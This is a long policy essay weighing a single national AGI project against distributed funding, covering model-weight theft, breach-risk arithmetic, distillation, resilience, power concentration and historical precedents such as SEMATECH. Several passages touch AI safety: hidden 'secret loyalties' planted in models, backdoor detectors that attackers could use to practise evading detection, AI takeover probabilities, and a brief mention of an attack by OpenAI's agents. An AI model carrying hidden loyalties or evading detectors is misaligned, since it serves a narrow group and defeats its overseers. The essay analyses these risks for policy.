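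OpenAI and Anthropic are at level 3 or just below it, according to two unnamed people quoted by the Financial Times on December 4, 2026. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the report, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, says on the record that neither is fully at level 3. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in August that its defenses were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said no leading developer had reached the required level of security. OpenAI replied that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

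A company at level 3 may also be less safe than it was in 2024. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI has removed much of the difference in labor and tools between state-backed hackers and individuals. A criminal gang might now attempt attacks that used to require an intelligence agency. Defenders can use the same tools, but they have to protect every route because an attacker needs only one.

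### Attack surface

A developer's attack surface is every point where a thief could get in. Forethought observes that part of it grows with the number of projects, since each needs its own security systems, and part grows with total size, since every employee and building is a possible way in. Merging five companies removes four sets of security systems but doesn't necessarily remove any staff or buildings. If the merged project grew much larger than the five companies combined, it could have a bigger attack surface than they did.

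Suppose three companies each trust 500 people with their best methods, and each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or 78 percent, whether or not the companies merge. But after a merger, a single leak could give away all three companies' methods instead of one company's.

Managers can reduce the damage by limiting what each person knows, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the most important principle for protecting algorithmic secrets. But the best argument for pooling was that researchers would see every result and could move between teams. A merged project that strictly limited what people knew would lose part of this advantage.

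The Manhattan Project faced the same conflict. Groves kept most workers ignorant of the project's purpose, but scientists inside Los Alamos could discuss the whole problem, which probably helped them solve it. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

Forethought expects a merged project to have more money for security and better access to government expertise. It also expects rival states to attack such a project harder and earlier, perhaps before the defenses are ready. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. Attacking five companies with standard operations therefore wouldn't stretch them, and security level 3 isn't designed to stop such operations. A national AGI project would surely justify a top-priority operation.

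Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which is already very capable and would be more motivated. Hastings-Woodhouse lists weight theft among the crises a centralized project would need to plan for.

### One vault or five?

If five sites each have an independent 5 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 23 percent. A single site would be more likely to be breached only if its own chance were higher than that, so it could attract many more attacks than each of the five and still be safer.

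This assumes that robbing any of the five sites does as much damage as robbing the single one. The threshold changes if their contents are worth different amounts:

| What the sites hold | A single site is worse if its yearly chance of a breach exceeds |
|---|---|
| All five hold equally good models, and one theft does all the damage | 23% |
| The same, but the single site's model is worth 1.5 times as much | 15% |
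| One of the five holds the best model, and the others hold models worth 60 percent as much | 16% |
| Each of the five holds a different fifth of the total value | 5% |

The top rows probably fit weights best, because the leading companies' models are similar and a thief gains little from stealing a second one. The bottom row fits research secrets better, since each company knows things the others don't. Merging could therefore make weights safer and research secrets less safe.

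The 5 percent figure looks optimistic for companies at level 3. If each site has a 30 percent chance of a breach each year, the chance of at least one breach is 83 percent. A single site is then better in the top row unless a thief is almost certain to succeed there. The worse the companies' security, the stronger the case for merging them to protect the weights. That case would be considerably weaker if a government raised every company to level 4.

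Sites also differ in security. If four sites each have a 5 percent risk of a breach and a fifth has a 30 percent risk, the chance of at least one breach is 43 percent. Halving the risk at the four better sites lowers it only to 37 percent, while bringing the worst site up to the others' standard lowers it to 23 percent. The risks are not really independent, because companies use much of the same software, and a shared flaw could let a thief into several of them in the same week.

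### Theft, publication and independent development

Dangerous capabilities also spread when developers publish them or when somebody else works them out. The instruments of a distributed approach have different effects on each route:

| Instrument | Theft | Publication | Independent development |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-style program | Each performer is another target | The agency can choose anything from open to classified | Funds rival approaches, so more teams learn to build advanced systems |
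| Focused research organization | Little worth stealing if the product is public | Usually the whole point | Gives everyone better tools |
| Public compute grant | Most users work with weights that are already public | Recipients must publish their results | Trains people but supplies too little compute for a frontier model |
| Prize challenge | Teams guard their methods until the contest ends | Some sponsors require winners to release their systems, as DARPA did | Attracts new teams to the problem |

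Most of this public work adds little to the risk of theft, because the teams doing it don't hold frontier weights. The exception would be a program that gave many outside teams copies of a closed model. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. RAND notes that once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it no longer has any value.

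Competitors can also copy a company's capabilities through its products. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American security agencies accused six firms based in China of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a report in which Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek, among other laboratories, of copying its models.

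A secret national project with no customers would close this route almost completely, which may be the clearest security advantage of consolidation. But businesses and the public couldn't use the models. Several companies could get part of the same protection by keeping their most capable models off general sale.

### What can be open?

Since 1985, American policy has been to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify work that needs protection. This policy is hard to apply to AI because the same result can be both basic science and a commercial secret. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but the company could have kept it secret.

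Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which discoveries should be secret, but they suggest asking how widely others could apply a method, how soon they would find it anyway, and what they would need to use it. A training method that helps only with 100,000 chips is useful to a rival state but not to a terrorist group. A cheap way to improve a model after training is useful to both, because a small team could apply it to a model that anyone can download. Such methods deserve the most caution, although they are also among the easiest for academics to study and publish.

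By these standards, much of the research in a distributed program can be open. A proof checker like Lean helps developers write secure software and gives attackers little they don't already have. Small-scale comparisons of new architectures can probably be open too, since turning a new architecture into a frontier model takes much more money. That would have to change if a new architecture suddenly worked much better than the transformer. Frontier weights, details of a company's security and recipes for dangerous biological work clearly need protection. Backdoor detectors fall in between, because defenders need them but attackers can use them to practice avoiding detection.

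Openness also has security benefits. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, after safeguards on closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. But anyone who downloads such a model can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't cut off a user who misuses it.

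### How long does secrecy last?

If an open-weight model soon matches a closed one, keeping the closed one secret only briefly delays the spread of its capabilities. The current lag is hard to state in months because it varies by task. Moonshot says Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. But it also says K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then only a month or two old, at rebuilding software projects from scratch. These are the company's own claims, and developers tend to publicize the tests they do well on.

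Suppose the overall lag is six months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that imply effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, the leaders' effective compute would grow by a factor of √15, or nearly four, in six months, so thieves who stole a new model would avoid having to close a roughly fourfold gap.

The short delay also makes the model easier to protect, because it has to stay secret for less time. If five sites have a 23 percent chance of at least one breach in a year, they have about a 12 percent chance in six months. Six months of secrecy is worth having if people use the time. For example, software companies could use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. Six months is much less useful against biological weapons, because building up stocks of vaccines and protective equipment takes longer.

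Consolidating American companies wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing weights. It might lengthen the lag by making distillation harder, but Transformer notes that nobody knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' skill. Access to chips probably matters more. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. The United States can control chip exports with or without a centralized AGI project.

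### Protecting many performers

Tiered access gives outsiders only the access their work requires. Most can send questions to a model, some can examine its internal computations, and very few can copy the weights. RAND recommends a narrow software interface and, at level 4, hardware that limits how much data can leave. If a research facility let out one gigabyte a day, a spy using the whole allowance would need more than five years to steal a two-terabyte model. A company with millions of customers couldn't work within that limit, so it would have to cap each machine and monitor thousands of them. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such caps work. Caps also don't prevent distillation, because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights.

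A government could instead keep copies of the most sensitive models in a secure shared facility, where university and company teams could run approved experiments without each holding the weights. But the facility would be another attractive target for thieves. At RAND's highest security level, it would have no outside connection and somebody would supervise every visitor, so ordinary experiments would take much longer. Security vetting could also exclude many foreign researchers.

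Common standards would help most at the least secure site, which accounts for much of the risk in the example above. A government could require minimum security from anyone who holds weights above a certain capability. RAND's levels provide a shared vocabulary for this, but RAND says they aren't a complete standard. A company could also meet a checklist and still leave a spare copy of its weights unprotected. The requirement should depend on what a team holds, not on who funds it. A 20-person FRO that makes public datasets doesn't need defenses against foreign spies, which would use up much of its budget.

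Government could also pay for some of the companies' security. Rosen wants officials to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with them. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, though it says it has no special expertise in security. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Even spending $1 billion a year on each of five companies would total $5 billion a year, or 1 percent of Stargate's planned $500 billion. Experts who can defend against foreign intelligence agencies are scarcer, and the government would have to divide them among the five companies. Government protection can also fail. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organizations that have suffered severe breaches.

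The larger drawback of tighter security is slower research. Rosen says better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says the companies should "be required to do a lot more". If a rule applied to all of them, no company would fall behind its rivals by tightening its security.

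## Does spreading the work protect against failure and concentrated power?

Theft is only one way a national AI effort can go wrong. Its technical approach could stall, an attack or accident could shut down a developer, politicians could cancel the work, or a small group could use it to take power. Having several developers reduces all four of these risks, but some much more than others.

### How close are the rivals?

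The damage from losing a leading developer depends on how far behind the others are. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the leading model had changed 17 times, and models had stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks.

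These were changes of model, and often the company stayed the same. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 replaced it 96 days later. In 2025, three OpenAI models in a row held first place. Epoch AI also counts every rise in score, including some too small to mean much.

It is more useful to ask how good the best remaining model would be if the leader disappeared. These are the best scores in Epoch AI's data for June 2026:

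| Developer | Best model | Score | When any model first scored that high |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | April 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | February 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | December 2025 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | November 2025 |

If OpenAI had closed that month, the United States would still have had a model with practically the same score. If Anthropic had closed too, the best American model would have been about four months behind. These gaps are rough because the margins of error are wide, but a second index also has several companies near the front. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

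Spreading the work across companies is good protection against an accident or attack that shuts down one of them. A consolidated project could get some of this protection by running two sites and storing copies of its weights at both. But that wouldn't help if the model turned out to be dangerous, or if an accident led the government to halt the whole project.

The index provides less evidence about what would happen if a technical approach stalled. The closest test came in late 2024, when OpenAI began selling models trained to reason at length before answering. Its models led the index for more than six months, and its rivals soon adopted the method. A merged project might have found the method as quickly, or its managers might have preferred to keep building larger models of the old kind.

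Fusion power may be a warning against concentrating work on one approach. When Davidson and Hadshar posted their Forethought paper on a single Western project to a forum, some readers argued that advocates of one reactor design, the tokamak, had won most of the government's money for decades and left the alternatives short of funding. Another reader replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics anyway. If so, funders may have settled on one design because fusion was so hard, and the narrow funding may have been a result of slow progress, not its cause.

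### What the developers have in common

Several developers can back one another up only if they don't all fail together. Nvidia designs most of the leading developers' chips, and a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, including Google's own. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing from Amazon and Microsoft. The leading developers all build on the transformer, so they share its technical limits. They are also concentrated in one country. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

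Developers hire some of the same outside firms to test their models, and several of the test incidents in 2026 involved the same contractor. A contractor's mistake can therefore cause problems for several developers at once, even if each is careful with its own systems.

Suppose each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of a long shutdown in a given year, and there is a 5 percent chance of a shared failure, such as a war over Taiwan, that stops all of them. With one developer, the chance that nobody is working is 14.5 percent. A second developer lowers it to 6 percent. Five lower it to about 5 percent, and adding more cannot bring it below that.

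A merger wouldn't remove these shared weaknesses. A government worried about resilience would gain more from a second source of advanced chips, or from research on other architectures, than from a sixth company.

### A cancelled collider and a surviving agency

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the US government began building in Texas. Supporters first put its cost at a little over $4 billion, and in 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to build it (Riordan, *A bridge too far*, 2016). By October 1993 the estimate was close to $11 billion, and Congress cancelled the collider after spending about $2 billion. It also set aside $640 million to close the project down (AIP, *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC*, 1993).

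AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) lists the reasons Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, including its rising cost, pressure to cut the deficit, poor accounting and a lack of foreign money. The space station had many of the same problems but survived, partly because it supported more jobs in more places. Europe's Large Hadron Collider also survived, though its cost rose from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs. Riordan credits its survival to its governing council, which represents the member countries and protected the project from yearly votes in any one parliament. He thinks a smaller American collider at an existing laboratory would probably have survived too.

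Big central projects can therefore last if enough politicians have a stake in them or if their funding doesn't depend on a yearly vote. An AGI project might struggle to find foreign partners if its stated purpose were American dominance in AI. President Reagan's administration launched the collider to restore American leadership in physics, and Riordan argues that this made it difficult to recruit other countries later.

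ARPA-E has survived several attempts to abolish it. The first Trump administration proposed closing the agency in its budgets for 2018 and 2019, according to AIP, and again for 2021. Congress instead gave it $366 million for 2019, about 4 percent more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency's survival was not guaranteed, since a House draft bill would have removed its funding, though influential senators opposed this (Thomas 2017, *Standoff Looms Between House and Senate over DOE R&D Funding*).

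The agency also lost time and money in ways that attracted much less attention. In 2017 the Energy Department had it withhold $91 million because officials expected Congress to agree to close the agency. GAO (2017), Congress's auditor, found that this broke the law, and the agency later released the money. A separate departmental review delayed awards that year, and teams told GAO that the uncertainty made it harder to hire staff and stay on schedule.

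More recently, budget cuts have had some of the effect that abolition would have had. In spring 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $300 million for ARPA-E, according to the newsletter *Appropriations Update*. That is 14 percent less than the year before and about 35 percent less than in 2025. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy plans one open competition and at most two new focused programs.

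One cancelled collider and one surviving agency don't prove that small programs last longer, since few people remember the small programs that Congress closed. Spreading the work has a clearer advantage when funding is cut. A partly built tunnel is useless to physicists, but an ARPA agency that loses a quarter of its budget can still fund about three-quarters as many projects. An abandoned AGI project would leave useful chips and models behind, but if the government had absorbed the private companies to create it, there might be no independent team left to continue the work.

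Spreading money among many performers gives less political protection when they all depend on one department. From early 2025 the Energy Department reviewed more than 20,000 grants. Holland & Knight's *Key Takeaways From The U.S. Department Of Energy's FY 2027 Budget Hearings* (2026), by a law firm that advises grant recipients, reports that officials cancelled several hundred and left thousands of recipients in doubt for a year or more. Over 80 percent eventually heard they could keep their awards, some with changes. That is a much better result than the collider's, but a single department still unsettled thousands of projects at once. Money from several agencies, states and foundations would be harder to freeze.

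### Would one project give too much power to too few people?

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any company has now, and no domestic rival with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses. The public would probably get less access to advanced AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner and more cheaply. The project would also work more closely with the government, since a president can give far more attention to one project than to five.

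At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. Forethought worries about "secret loyalties", hidden biases that make an AI serve its developers or some other small group. These would be harder to detect if few outside experts could examine the system. But Davidson and Hadshar concede that competition could also make them easier to plant, because a chief executive in a close race has an excuse for skipping checks.

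Forethought suggests several safeguards. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The project could be required to publish what its systems can do and how risky they are. Laws could limit its ties to the government and stop it from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies.

Forethought doubts these measures would be enough, because they would be policies that the people in charge could reverse, whereas a company with rivals loses customers if it stops selling good products. It says it has seen no convincing plan for making a project obey the rules once it is powerful enough to ignore them.

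Forethought calls the overall effect of centralizing very unclear, but its best guess is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen. Running either one well probably depends on a competent government, so officials who would run a single project badly would probably also regulate several companies badly.

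One reply is that a few companies, run by unelected managers, already hold much of this power. Only two were at the very top of the index in June 2026. Forethought accepts that a merger would matter less if power were going to concentrate anyway. A company that used AI to speed up its own research could pull far ahead without a merger.

To keep one developer from getting too far ahead, Forethought suggests making the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this would limit the leader's advantage to about ten months. Selling the weights would also give thieves more copies to steal.

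A second reply, which one reader made to Davidson and Hadshar, is that rule by almost any human group would be better than permanent rule by machines. They answered that this isn't obvious, since some dictatorships could be worse than extinction, and that a merger might raise the risk of losing control of AI by speeding up the race with China.

Much of this disagreement is about how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add 4 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 10 percent, the merger removes only 2 points and isn't worth it. At 50 percent, it removes 10 points and is worth it. The break-even point is 20 percent. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and it also doubts that a merger would reduce the risk of takeover much. Someone who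 thinks takeover is likely would still need to show that one project would be more careful than several regulated ones.

### Resilience makes it harder to stop

When several developers have models with similar scores, a country is better protected if one of them fails, but it also helps less if one of them chooses to stop. If OpenAI had halted work in June 2026 because its best model seemed dangerous, Anthropic could have continued with a model that scored almost the same. A company also gives up a lot by waiting, since leading models have typically stayed on top for only about seven weeks. The pauses of 2026 lasted about that long or less.

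Suppose each developer has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping when a warning sign appears. A single project would stop 80 percent of the time, while two companies would both stop 64 percent of the time, and five would all stop 33 percent. Davidson and Hadshar agree that one project would be easier to stop because fewer people would have to consent. But an enforceable government order could stop several companies too, and a single project isn't necessarily cautious. If its leaders ignored the warning, no domestic rival could show that a safer method worked.

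Davidson thinks that, for now, one careful developer can do a lot of good for the rest by finding a way to make AI reliably safe, or by producing experimental evidence of danger that its rivals couldn't ignore. He accepts that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of destroying civilization, because a single reckless developer could then do irreparable harm. In a later exchange, after becoming more worried about racing, he wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. The shutdown example above supports this, since the second developer provides most of the protection, while a sixth adds almost none and is one more company that has to agree to stop.

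## Which parts could be centralized and which left to many performers?

A government can choose a different structure for each part of a national AI effort. Two developers may be enough to train frontier models, but safety research needs far more than two teams. The choice for each part should depend on whether the work gets cheaper when one organization does more of it, and whether different teams would make different discoveries.

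These two considerations can favor the same arrangement. Suppose a set of tests for dangerous abilities costs $20 million to develop and $1 million to run on each model. If five companies each developed their own set and ran it on one model, they would spend $105 million in total. If a government paid for two independent sets and ran both on all five models, it would spend $50 million, and each model would be tested with two sets instead of one.

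| Function | Is it cheaper in one place? | Does variety help? | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Slightly | Yes, for technical goals | Elected officials divide the money among broad purposes, and program managers set technical targets |
| Security standards | Yes | Yes, in how developers meet them | One minimum standard, with a choice of defenses |
| Testing | Yes | Yes | Two or three testing organizations with access to every developer |
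| Secure compute | Yes | A little | Two sites with separate managers |
| Training the largest models | Yes | Yes, if scaling isn't enough | A few developers under common rules |
| Safety research | Only for experiments on frontier models | Yes, a lot | Many grants, plus shared access to large models |
| Applications | Rarely | Yes | Many companies, with public agencies as customers |

Someone has to divide the money among these functions, but a single plan for all of them can omit something important, as DARPA's Strategic Computing plan omitted networking. A security standard should specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop and leave the method open. If every developer bought the same product, a single flaw could expose all of them.

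Training the largest models is the hardest part to assign, because whether to pool resources or try a variety of approaches depends on whether scaling is enough to reach AGI. Either way, many teams can run the cheaper experiments that come before a large training run.

Safety research is easier to divide. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are well placed to do alignment work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent researchers widen the range of ideas. OpenAI has an interest in keeping the frontier work, but the division makes sense. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* would centralize more of the research, arguing that little time remains and a central project could act quickly and decisively. But acting decisively is less useful when nobody knows which safety method will work.

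One weakness of grants is that they can stop. Britain's AI Security Institute is unlikely to run a program similar to its Alignment Project in 2026, according to the project's website, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### What SEMATECH pooled

SEMATECH, a DARPA-backed consortium of 14 American chip companies formed in 1987, is the best-studied mixture of this kind. Its members pooled research on how to make chips but competed in designing and selling them. Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, 1996). About 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan from the members for 6 to 30 months.

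According to Irwin and Klenow, the consortium might have raised members' research spending by committing them to do more research that also helped their rivals, or lowered it by letting them stop duplicating one another's work.

Under their formula, members could save money even if a dollar of consortium research were worth only 10 cents of a member's own research. If 14 equal members each pay in a dollar and the government matches it, the $28 pool is worth $2.80 to each member. Each can then cut its own laboratory budget by $2.80, a net saving of $1.80. Without the government's money, each member would still get $1.40 for its dollar, so the companies would have had a reason to share anyway. But even with the match, a member that paid nothing and kept its access would lose only 20 cents of benefit, so the consortium needed compulsory fees.

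Using data on 71 semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993, Irwin and Klenow estimated that Sematech membership led companies to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. That supports the second explanation. The members may have got the same research for less money, which is efficient but would have disappointed a government that wanted more private research.

The estimate is shaky because the sample included only 6 of the 14 members and companies chose whether to join. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 study published by the National Research Council, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 companies directly. Of the five that replied, three reported no change in total spending and two reported a cut.

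It is also unclear how much SEMATECH helped the industry recover from Japanese competition. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. But according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, Irwin and Klenow thought the recovery owed more to a falling dollar, trade agreements with Japan and the declining importance of memory chips.

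The fees favored large companies. A company with $5 billion in chip sales paid 0.3 percent of its sales, while one with $50 million would have paid 2 percent. Executives at smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

SEMATECH's purpose also shifted. The consortium's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had moved away from developing processes for more advanced chips.

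An AI version could pool testing tools, security engineering and some safety experiments while the companies competed on models. But they might treat the pool as a replacement for their own safety work and spend the savings on making models more capable. A government could require contributions on top of each company's existing safety budget, though companies could relabel other work as safety to meet the requirement.

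### Who would own, pay and decide

Several proposals cover the whole of AGI development, including ownership.

| Proposal | Who owns it | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's open global investment | Shareholders around the world, including governments | Investors | Company boards, within the host government's rules |
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Mostly member countries, with some shares for companies | Members, in proportion to their shares | Member countries, with the United States holding most votes |
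| Operation Warp Speed for AI | Private companies | Mostly the companies, with public money for a few projects | Companies run the research, and the government sets definitions and tests |

Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the race model, wants companies to build AGI and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, so taxpayers wouldn't need to fund it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Bostrom argues that foreign investors would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned, and that wealthy shareholders would resist an attempt to nationalize it.

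Bostrom would allow several classes of shares, with, for example, 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the first class made up 90 percent of the shares, the second 9.9 percent and the third 0.1 percent, the third would have about 35 percent of the votes and the first about 31 percent. Bostrom says that control should ideally be spread widely too, but the share structure does not guarantee this.

This weakens his argument that open investment would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership and 0.96 for a project that only Americans owned, in equal shares. The difference is small, and unequal voting rights could reverse it for control, though probably not for profits.

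The host government would also have to keep the power to stop a dangerous model while promising never to seize the company. To make that promise believable, Bostrom suggests placing data centers in several countries, or giving foreign governments switches that a group of them could use together to shut down the American sites. Washington seems unlikely to agree to the switches. Bostrom also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances very quickly, so he suggests placing officials inside the company. With enough officials inside, the company would start to resemble the government project he wants to avoid.

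Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts for AGI the structure of Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The organization would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. If compute grows fivefold a year, runs of that size would put the project 8 to 17 months ahead.

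The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing the AI's basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

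The United States might be able to pass the first of those tests by itself. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which is more than the required two-thirds. Other countries would be protected mainly by the second test, because the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. The founders would also hold parts of the encrypted weights and have their own off switches for the data centers.

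Members would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. At recent growth rates, the leading companies had probably passed that level by early 2026, so the treaty would immediately affect their main projects. Cost is another obstacle. Forethought says the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the American share would be at least $520 billion.

The plan would answer part of Davidson and Hadshar's objection to a single Western project, since foreign governments could block the project's worst uses. Forethought calls the plan tentative and a work in progress. Forethought's earlier paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, doesn't claim the Intelsat model is clearly better than CERN or the Manhattan Project.

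The Warp Speed proposals leave much more to companies. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye wants the government to define and test for an AI that could do ten years of AI research in one. The government would also coordinate compute, protect companies from spies and fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups. Laye is certain that a well-coordinated effort would succeed within a year, but the government never adopted his plan, so the claim is untested.

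His list leaves out a large advance order, one of the vaccine program's most useful tools. Companies already expect to profit from automating their own research, so an order might not speed them up much. *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu, 2023) advises checking the state of the underlying science before copying the program. The science was more settled for vaccines than it is for AI.

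AI Futures' *AI 2040* combines central control and competition in nearly the opposite way. It describes a future in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The pace of development would be centrally controlled, while the work would be spread more widely than it is now. This scenario depends on the United States and China cooperating.

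*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes a much smaller government role. If slowing down became necessary, officials would define when automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks, then give companies past that point incentives to move resources to safer work. The official American position should be clearer in early 2027, when the Super Intelligence Force is due to report. That report will recommend a role for the federal government, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

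### Choices in Europe and China

European politicians have supported both a "CERN for AI", which would pool researchers and equipment, and something more like DARPA. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed an AI research council modeled partly on CERN. The same year, Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness recommended turning the European Innovation Council's program for early-stage technology into a real ARPA-type agency. In November 2025 the Commission started RAISE, a pilot with about €107 million that connects existing institutions and has no single laboratory like CERN's.

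The CERN model does not fit frontier AI well. Physicists share a collider because no company wants to build one, while companies already own far more AI chips than European universities do. Bostrom adds that a CERN for AGI would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies, since its staff would come from many countries. These objections apply much less to a shared European center that publishes safety research.

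Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is funding several new approaches to AI in parallel through a €125 million contest. SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) rules out incremental improvements to existing designs, and teams had to promise at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as energy use or the amount of data a model needs.

In July 2026 a jury chose ten teams from five countries, according to SPRIND (2026). One is training a model on the weights of other neural networks, and others are working on robots or on systems that keep learning as they are used. SPRIND pays them in stages:

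| Stage | Teams | Maximum per team | Total if every place is filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 to February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| Second stage | Up to 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| Final stage, ending in autumn 2028 | Up to 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

This follows Scherer's advice to run several attempts at once, in rounds. SPRIND takes no shares in the companies. In late 2026, all ten teams were still in the first stage. The plan is weakest after 2028. A winner will have received at most €26.5 million, while SPRIND reports that AMI Labs in Paris raised more than $1 billion in its first funding round. SPRIND promises to help each winner raise €1 billion, but investors' decisions will depend on results that a small model may not be able to achieve.

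China's government sets broad goals and leaves much of the work to competing companies. Its 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Officials then assigned companies particular fields, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. Cities and provinces run their own funds, and some give companies vouchers for computing time.

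Laye overstates Beijing's control in writing that it directly oversees AI research. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, grew out of a hedge fund and wasn't one of the companies chosen in 2017. Local competition has also produced waste. Central goals don't prevent duplication if every local official wants credit for meeting the same goal. In July 2025, Xi Jinping publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

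### Where mixtures fail

A shared facility can become a gatekeeper without anybody intending it. In a simple queue model, jobs of varying length arrive at random and one machine handles them in turn. If the machine is busy a fraction *r* of the time, the average wait is *r*/(1 − *r*) times the length of an average job. If the average job takes five days, researchers wait 20 days on average when the machine is busy 80 percent of the time, and 95 days when it is busy 95 percent of the time. Managers who have to justify an expensive machine to legislators will want it to look busy, so a secure national facility could easily end up with the longer queue. They would then have to decide who goes first, and well-known teams with conventional projects would probably do best. A second site would give other teams somewhere else to apply.

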